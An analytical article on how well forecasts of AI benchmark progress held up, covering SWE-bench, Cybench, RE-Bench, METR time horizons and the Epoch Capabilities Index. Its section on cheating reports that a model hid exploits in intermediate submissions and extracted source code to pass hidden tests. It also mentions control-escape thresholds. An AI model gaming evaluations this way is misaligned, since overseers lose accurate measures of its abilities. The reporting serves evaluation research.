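OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The later group had a large advantage on FrontierMath, where OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24%, compared with a previous best of 2%.

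The survey's near-perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive because it pooled two groups whose errors happened to offset each other. Respondents who answered before o3 had expected less progress in a year than OpenAI announced within weeks. Epoch AI puts their median about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median after o3 about 10 points above it.

The baseline was also uncertain. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, but the year-end result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's highest score was closer to 18.7%.

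The announcement may have pushed forecasts for SWE-bench Verified too high. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents cited that score when explaining their answers. But Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. They accepted only single attempts, since a programmer at work can't check several solutions against the hidden tests. By their rule, the record at the end of 2024 was 62%. Someone who started from 71.7% was starting almost 10 points too high, and would naturally expect scores to be near the maximum a year later.

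Metaculus had the same questions open in February 2025, when Pimpale's team published its formula. The Metaculus forecasts were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench and 52.3% for OSWorld. The SWE-bench forecast was closer to the result than the formula's or the survey's, but it came from four people and had moved by 12 points within a week.

### Cybench and the missing score

The formula and the survey both gave forecasts for Cybench that were far too low. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, but the survey's organizers did not know this and told respondents that the record was 35%. The survey's median forecast of 62% was 1.11 above that record in log-odds. The same increase from 45% gives 71%, which would have cut the error from 20 percentage points to 11.

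Pimpale's team had no Cybench score for o1 either. In the team's own tests, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 20% of the tasks. The team's low- and high-elicitation forecasts for Cybench were close together, and the researchers suggested this was because few people had yet tried hard to get good scores on it. If so, better setups could produce large gains that a curve fitted to existing scores could not account for.

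Epoch AI infers other mistakes from the survey answers. Some people based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extrapolating past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because of the scrutiny they would bring, but the year-end result came from a company's own test. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, explains on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Counting the missing task as a failure lowers the score only slightly, to 80%.

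### RE-Bench and OSWorld are less comparable

In the table, the formula's forecast for RE-Bench misses by much more than the survey's, partly because the formula started from a lower score. It started from 0.51, the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's data. The survey's materials listed the same model at 0.61, based on the best of 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem. Pimpale's curve for RE-Bench has a ceiling of 1.67, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's creators thought achievable on its problems. Along such a curve, the growth that takes a score from 0.51 to the formula's forecast of 0.73 would take 0.61 to about 0.84. By this rough calculation, the lower start accounts for about a quarter of the formula's miss of 0.40, and the rest is an underestimate of progress.

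The result is also uncertain. The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems, while the survey asked about all seven. The maximum scores that the survey listed for individual problems range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. Without two of the problems, that average could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two were left out. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. The survey's forecast was clearly closer than 0.73, but the evidence is too uncertain to establish that it missed by only 0.03.

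OSWorld's maintainers replaced or edited most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the survey's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

### AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In it, the group forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% at the time of writing to 85% by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the actual best score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

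The forecast, made a few months ahead, missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by only 2.5. The record was still below 85% at the end of the year. The starting figure of 72% appears to be o3's reported score. Binksmith and colleagues put the best single-attempt score in May 2025 at 70%. A forecast of no change from that score would have missed by 4.5 points, still less than half the scenario's error.

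The SWE-bench forecast was one of the scenario's worst. Across all the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, the group estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted when each category gets equal weight. The figure is 75% when each prediction gets equal weight, but nearly half of the predictions are about compute. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

### Flawed problems and the assumed ceiling

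The forecasts from the formula, the survey and *AI 2027* were all too high for SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that no agent could reach 100% without cheating. Pimpale's team assumed a ceiling of 100% for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on", at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If none of those problems could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the 80.9% reached in late 2025.

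Before the audit, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores to about 80%. It cited other analyses that put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%, and its own tests, in which at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. That is more than 83.6%, so if OpenAI's count is right, models must have passed some of the faulty tests. They could have passed by luck or because they had seen the original fix during training. OpenAI's audit did find that frontier models had seen some of the problems. The ceiling therefore depends partly on how much of the benchmark a model has memorized.

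A lower ceiling makes a real difference to the forecast. Going from the 62.2% of December 2024 to the formula's 87% adds 1.40 to the log-odds, if the ceiling is 100%. The same growth toward other ceilings gives these forecasts:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for January 2026 | Miss against 80.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 6 points too high |
| 90% | 81% | almost none |
| 83.6% | 77% | 4 points too low |

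This correction is rough, because refitting the curve with a lower ceiling would also make it steeper and raise the last two forecasts somewhat. Still, it suggests that the formula overshot because of faulty problems, not because it projected too fast a rate of improvement. The two forecasts that used Arena ratings and high elicitation shared the same line from date to rating, so an error in that line alone could not have made one too high and the other too low. With the lowest ceiling, both would be too low. The reasoning models of 2025 could then explain both misses, and the team had warned that its method did not account for them.

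In principle, forecasters could have checked for faulty problems in advance. But OpenAI had paid programmers to remove bad problems when it created the Verified version, so most people had reason to think the highest achievable score was close to 100%. Some survey respondents still expected scores to stall at around 90%.

Faulty tests can also accept bad solutions. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found that maintainers of these software projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass the tests. Even a perfect forecast of the SWE-bench score would therefore have been a poor guide to how much usable code agents could write.

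### The formula against the crowd, and against its backtest

On the two benchmarks where the comparison is reasonably fair, the formula was closer to the result by 1 point and by 4 points. The difference on Cybench is less than two tasks. On RE-Bench the survey was much closer, partly because it started from better data. Dividing RE-Bench scores by 1.67 puts them on the same scale as the others. The typical error over all three benchmarks is then 0.17 for the formula and 0.12 for the survey. Without RE-Bench, it is 0.12 for the formula and 0.15 for the survey. Three results are too few to establish that either method is better, and the ranking depends on whether RE-Bench, the least comparable of the three, is included.

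Anyone can rerun the formula with new data, and its forecasts don't depend on a respondent's mood or reading habits. But the survey's respondents could use information that the formula ignored, such as the announcement of o3 or the effort that companies put into particular benchmarks. That information seems to have made their forecasts slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified and probably improved them on RE-Bench.

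The backtest had suggested a typical error of 0.095 for the chosen forecasting method. The actual errors were about a quarter larger across SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and about four-fifths larger with RE-Bench included. The researchers had given a reason to expect larger errors. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, whereas the January 2026 forecasts reached about a year beyond the newest model in the data.

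Another difference is that the backtest used openly available models on six question-answering benchmarks, whereas the real forecasts were for agents built mostly on closed models. Some of the leaderboard scores used in the backtest also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest Arena rating in the set but scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while Llama 3.1 70B scores 31%. Qwen more likely wrote its answers in a format the grader rejected than got nearly all of them wrong. Such scores may have inflated the backtest error. If so, correcting them would widen the gap between the backtest error and the real errors.

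Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed that score before the end of 2025, about a year early but inside the interval, which was easy to hit because it spanned almost eight years. For a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, they gave March 2026 as the most likely date and October 2025 to September 2027 as the interval. The record was 80.9% at the end of 2025, so no agent had reached 90% in the first three months of the interval.

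### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again and accepted answers until 25 January 2026. They do not appear to have published the median forecasts, and the questions resolve on 31 December 2026. One question is about the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. Manifold has a prediction market with the same rules, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In March 2026, its prices implied a 62% chance that the highest score would be at least 170.

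Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by August an AI system had finished a Pokémon game without special help and several had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both tasks on the 80% list. Of the tasks on the 20% list, she thought AI systems had met the spirit of her test of publishable mathematical research but were still far from organizing a wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

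Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026, including about his own forecasts. He finds that AI experts underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters underestimated it more, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Cotra scored her own predictions with help from two AI models, and the scoring of several tasks is debatable. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI systems.

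## Extrapolating METR's time horizon

A benchmark scored in percent stops measuring progress once agents get close to the maximum. In March 2025 METR proposed a scale without a maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, so anyone could extend the trend to a future date, and later models have since tested it.

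A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts new measurements, reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa's team assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are software tasks from a collection called HCAST that take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are the RE-Bench problems, which METR rates at eight hours each. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If two people succeeded, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is two hours. For 21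 tasks, the team used researchers' estimates instead.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The team counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, σ is a sigmoid, and h and β are the fitted horizon and steepness. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The model then succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in the real data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

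A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, but the exponential fitted much better.

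### Seven months or four

The paper also estimated a shorter doubling time of 143 days from 2024 models alone, and o3 lay clearly above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this faster trend because only seven frontier models dated from 2024 and early 2025. METR later described the recent trend as a doubling every four months, or about 122 days.

The choice of tasks also affects the rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the same method gave a doubling time of about 70 days. Annotators estimated the human times for that benchmark by imagining an engineer already familiar with the code, and they seem to have underestimated how long METR's contractors would need for the easiest problems. Underestimating those times lowers the horizons of weak models, which makes progress look faster.

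For a long-range forecast, the doubling time matters far more than the starting horizon. An earlier version of the paper gave an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and doubles it every 218 days, reaching one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1. If the true starting horizon were half as long, that date would come 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would come 4.8 years later. In the current version, the long-run trend reaches the one-month horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Under the faster trend, there is a 50% probability that it arrives in late 2026 or 2027.

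### Both rates against later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the best model in the first version of the paper. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, version 1.1, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. The next table extrapolates that figure at both rates to three later models and compares the results with METR's published version 1.1 measurements for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

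| Model | Released | Doubling in 207 days | Doubling in 122 days | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 min | 152 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 min | 283 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 h | 7.1 h | about 12 h | 5–66 h |

All three models did better than either rate predicted. The seven-month forecasts were too low by factors of 2.1, 2.1 and 3.8, and each fell below the model's interval. The four-month forecasts were too low by factors of 1.4, 1.1 and 1.7, but each fell inside the interval. Even the seven-month rate was much more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been too low by a factor of 12 for Opus 4.6.

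A forecaster in early 2025 did not have the version 1.1 tasks, though. On the original tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, and the comparison changes:

| Model | Doubling in 207 days | Doubling in 122 days | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 min | 142 min | 138 min | 68–281 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 137 min | 257 min | 162 min | 75–350 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 140 min | 264 min | 289 min | 110–1,268 min |

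In this table, the four-month rate's forecast was almost exactly right for GPT-5 and about 9% too low for Opus 4.5, while the seven-month rate's forecasts were too low for every model. But all of these forecasts fall inside the measured intervals. The four-month rate did better for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on both sets of tasks, but the seven-month rate was closer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Progress appears clearly faster than either rate only on the newer set. METR had also published two rates, which gave it two chances to be right, and it had put more trust in the one that did worse for most of these models.

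### How new tasks changed the trend

Version 1.1 has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or about two and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months. It raised Opus 4.5's by 11% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Lower values for the older models and higher values for the newer ones made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the old and new estimates used the same values for them.

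METR considers the new suite better and thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which had little effect. A forecast of the time horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR is using when the forecast comes due, just as a forecast for OSWorld depended on later edits to its tasks.

### Why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not settle the rate

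In November 2025 METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR reported that this lay between the predictions of the two trends and inside the 95% intervals of both. The result fit both trends because, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two forecasts differed by a factor of 1.9, while the ends of the measured interval differed by a factor of 4.7 (see the second table). The forecasts would not differ by a factor of 4.7 until December 2026.

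Choices in the analysis can also affect which trend the result is closer to. Removing seven tasks that METR identified as faulty raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. It rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted as successes the reward hacks, in which the model exploits a flaw in the test. Both figures are nearer the four-month forecast, while the published figure is nearer the seven-month one. But removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so it would probably have raised the starting point of the forecasts too.

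The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any one measurement. If METR's sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the ratio between two models' horizons changes much less. Several models together can therefore support a growth rate even when each model's confidence interval is very wide.

### A bound for April 2026

METR used the trend to make a dated forecast for OpenAI's models. It wanted an upper limit on what the company might build in the next six months, to judge whether such models could take over AI research or survive on their own outside human control. The calculation had three parts:

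1. METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It extended each growth rate from that horizon, but treated the model as if it had existed 60 days before its release, since OpenAI might have had something similar in internal use by then.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections.

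The extrapolation gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which was cautious given the starting point of 2 hours 42 minutes. With the 60-day shift, that starting point grows to 5.4 hours by mid-April if it doubles every seven months, and to 8.8 hours if it doubles every four. The bound is higher because it also allows for a better starting model and a faster rate than the central estimates.

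METR made its projection on the condition that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute would break the trend. It also noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours by Lee's figures, less than half the 13.4-hour bound. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026. That model's horizon was below 16 hours, since Claude Mythos Preview was the first to pass that level. GPT-5.4 could therefore have exceeded the bound only if its horizon was between 13.4 and 16 hours, which would be higher than Opus 4.6's.

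This is a modest success, because a forecast of no change would also have stayed under the bound, and the released models don't show what OpenAI was using internally. The central projections are more informative. For the date of GPT-5.2's release, the four-month rate with the 60-day shift gave 4.3 hours on the original tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55%, and applying the same increase to the projection gives 6.7 hours, close to the measured 6 hours.

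METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That estimate is above the forecast's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, but it doesn't count as a miss, because METR made the forecast only for OpenAI and the interval includes the bound. As a limit for the whole industry, the bound would probably have been wrong a month early.

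The condition about trend breaks may have mattered at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR later studied the company's internal research and found that Anthropic's models' scores on a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If so, a break had begun at one leading developer before METR published its bound for another. A forecast with such a condition can be useful for planning, but it is hard to prove wrong because any large miss is also evidence that the trend broke.

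### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its suite includes tasks that the model sometimes fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could put only a loose upper limit on its horizon. METR's David Rein warned in a post, which Lee quotes, that such results are very noisy. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

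The limits of METR's original task suite were apparent before Opus 4.6. METR had considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best performance any agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR's bound for April 2026 was therefore near the limit of what the original suite could measure.

Version 1.1 raised the limit, but only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so one extra success among those five raises their success rate by 20 percentage points. On the curve with a β of 0.6, going from 40% to 60% corresponds to more than doubling the horizon, although a real fit also uses shorter tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and not robust enough to extrapolate.

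The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the others. An error that affected all tasks equally would barely change the growth rate. But if the estimates for long tasks were too high and the measured times for short tasks were right, the recent trend would look too steep.

With so little data near the 50% point, the estimate also depends on how the curve is fitted. Suppose a model succeeds on 73% of four-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 12.7 hours if the slope, β, is 0.6, and at 16 hours if β is 0.5. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

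The first table uses measurements of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 from before the correction. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the same proportion as Opus 4.6's, it would be about 265 minutes, slightly below the four-month forecast of 283 minutes. The seven-month forecasts for both models were only just outside the original intervals and might fall inside the corrected ones.

### When the model cheats

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Reviewers check suspicious runs and normally rescore successful cheats as failures. The treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by a factor of 1.4. In its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found time horizons ranging from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated.

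That is a factor of about 25, or a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

No scoring rule solves this problem completely. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping such attempts leaves less data on the hard tasks, where models probably cheat most often. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating that nobody notices also counts as a success. A 2025 forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon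 could have been right or wrong by a factor of ten depending on the scoring rule, which the forecaster had no reason to specify.

### Whether the 80% horizon grows as fast

Most users need an agent that succeeds more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) infers from this that if the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon and both double every seven months, then in 14 months agents will succeed 80% of the time at tasks they complete half the time today.

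The rule worked for one-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and 12 months later METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 63 minutes. But the two horizons grew at different rates in between. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original tasks doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 26 to 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from about 5 to nearly 11, and was about 14 in METR's first figures for Opus 4.6. Some of this increase is probably noise in the 50% horizon, which depends most on the longest tasks.

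The slow growth of the 80% horizon counted against faster-than-exponential forecasts. When METR published GPT-5's result, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with such a curve from *AI 2027*, which the commenter read as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 30 minutes on the original tasks in November. But the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, released the same month, was slightly above the faster exponential trend.

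### Objections to human time as a measure

Some critics object to the scale itself. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the premise flawed, because how long a person takes is a strange measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. One of his examples is a payment-processing program that took METR's experts nearly 24 hours on average, largely because of its many rules about time zones and currencies.

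Kwa and colleagues have evidence that the time humans take to complete a task is still informative. The logarithm of that time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. However, the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and the team acknowledges that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. Human time is therefore more useful for comparing GPT-2 with o3 than for ranking two models released a month apart.

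In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people to time them. METR concedes much of the first objection. Its tasks are scored automatically, rarely punish a single mistake, and involve no other people. Models did worse on the suite's messier tasks, but Kwa's team found that they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. That comparison can't show how models would do on work messier than anything in the suite, and METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

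METR's task times depend on the sample of people because it uses only successful attempts, which were 286 of 558 on the longer tasks. If the slowest people tend to give up, the recorded times are too short, probably most of all on the hardest tasks. The times depend even more on who the people are. On five problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who knows the project.

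METR generally answers that a constant error in the human times would not change the growth rate. Even if the horizons were ten times too long, agents would reach a given true horizon only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at one doubling every seven months. This argument supports the estimated growth rate, but not claims about what agents can do in an actual job. METR's paper forecast horizons on software tasks, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many readers had taken METR's paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years.

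### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a separate check, using records of actual work inside the company to estimate how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

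These percentages allow a rough estimate of the horizon. If the two groups represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a line through the log-odds crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That implies a doubling roughly every five months, which is between METR's two rates. But these horizons are far shorter than on METR's tasks, where Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours before OpenAI's period began.

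Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data at OpenAI and Google that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. It finds that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The lines through OpenAI's percentages also show slow growth in the 80% horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, though this requires extending them well below the shortest tasks in the data. So OpenAI's figures are compatible with fairly fast growth at 50% and very slow growth at 80%. The figures also don't come from a fixed test, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

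METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on human time alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure is closer to research, but so far it covers only one task, and forecasters have no long series of results to extrapolate.

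### METR's figures for November 2026

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's task suite now includes much longer tasks. The models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment.

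If a working week means 40 hours, both of the rates from 2025 were too slow. Starting from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every seven months gives 6.4 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Doubling every four months gives 24 hours, which is too short by a factor of 1.7. The 89-day doubling time that METR measured in January 2026 gives 76 hours, which is too long by a factor of 1.9. These comparisons again mix different sets of tasks, and the press reported the figure of a week as a round number.

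A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1 from early 2026, found the same pace and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet, but it could still come in 2027.

The paper's forecast of a one-month (167-hour) horizon is also still open. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would need to double about twice more to reach that length. At the latest rate, it would do so around April 2027, within the range that Kwa and colleagues derived from the faster trend. Even if growth slowed immediately to a doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach one month in late 2027, before the paper's main 80% interval begins in mid-2028.

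## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the hard benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, rose from about 0.5% to 62.7%. Over the same period, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, rose from 158.6 to 166, at roughly its usual pace. A straight-line extrapolation would have predicted the index well but ARC-AGI-3 very badly. This can happen because the score on a single test can climb from near the minimum to near the maximum while a model's general ability improves only slightly.

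### One scale for many benchmarks

The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula:

score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is a sigmoid, C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, defined as the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with ability. The formula resembles those of item response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Examiners use these methods to compare students who sat different tests.

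The same idea lets researchers compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The hard benchmark is then 2 units more difficult. If model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 2 units above A's, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easy one.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimate these models' abilities at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 index points. That conversion puts o3 at 146.7, close to its published index score of 147.1.

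Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but only an average score is available for many benchmarks, so the index uses averages. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately, so FrontierMath may have more influence than it would as a single entry.

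The index also reduces each model to a single ability score, whereas Ruan's team kept three components. This works fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its ability score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

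Epoch now calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167. At 15 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores represents about five months of progress.

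Scores for the strongest models are uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, explains that most benchmarks in Anthropic's own version of the index were below that model's level, which made the model's score less certain. Epoch keeps adding newer tests, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven in July.

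### How well the trend predicted later models

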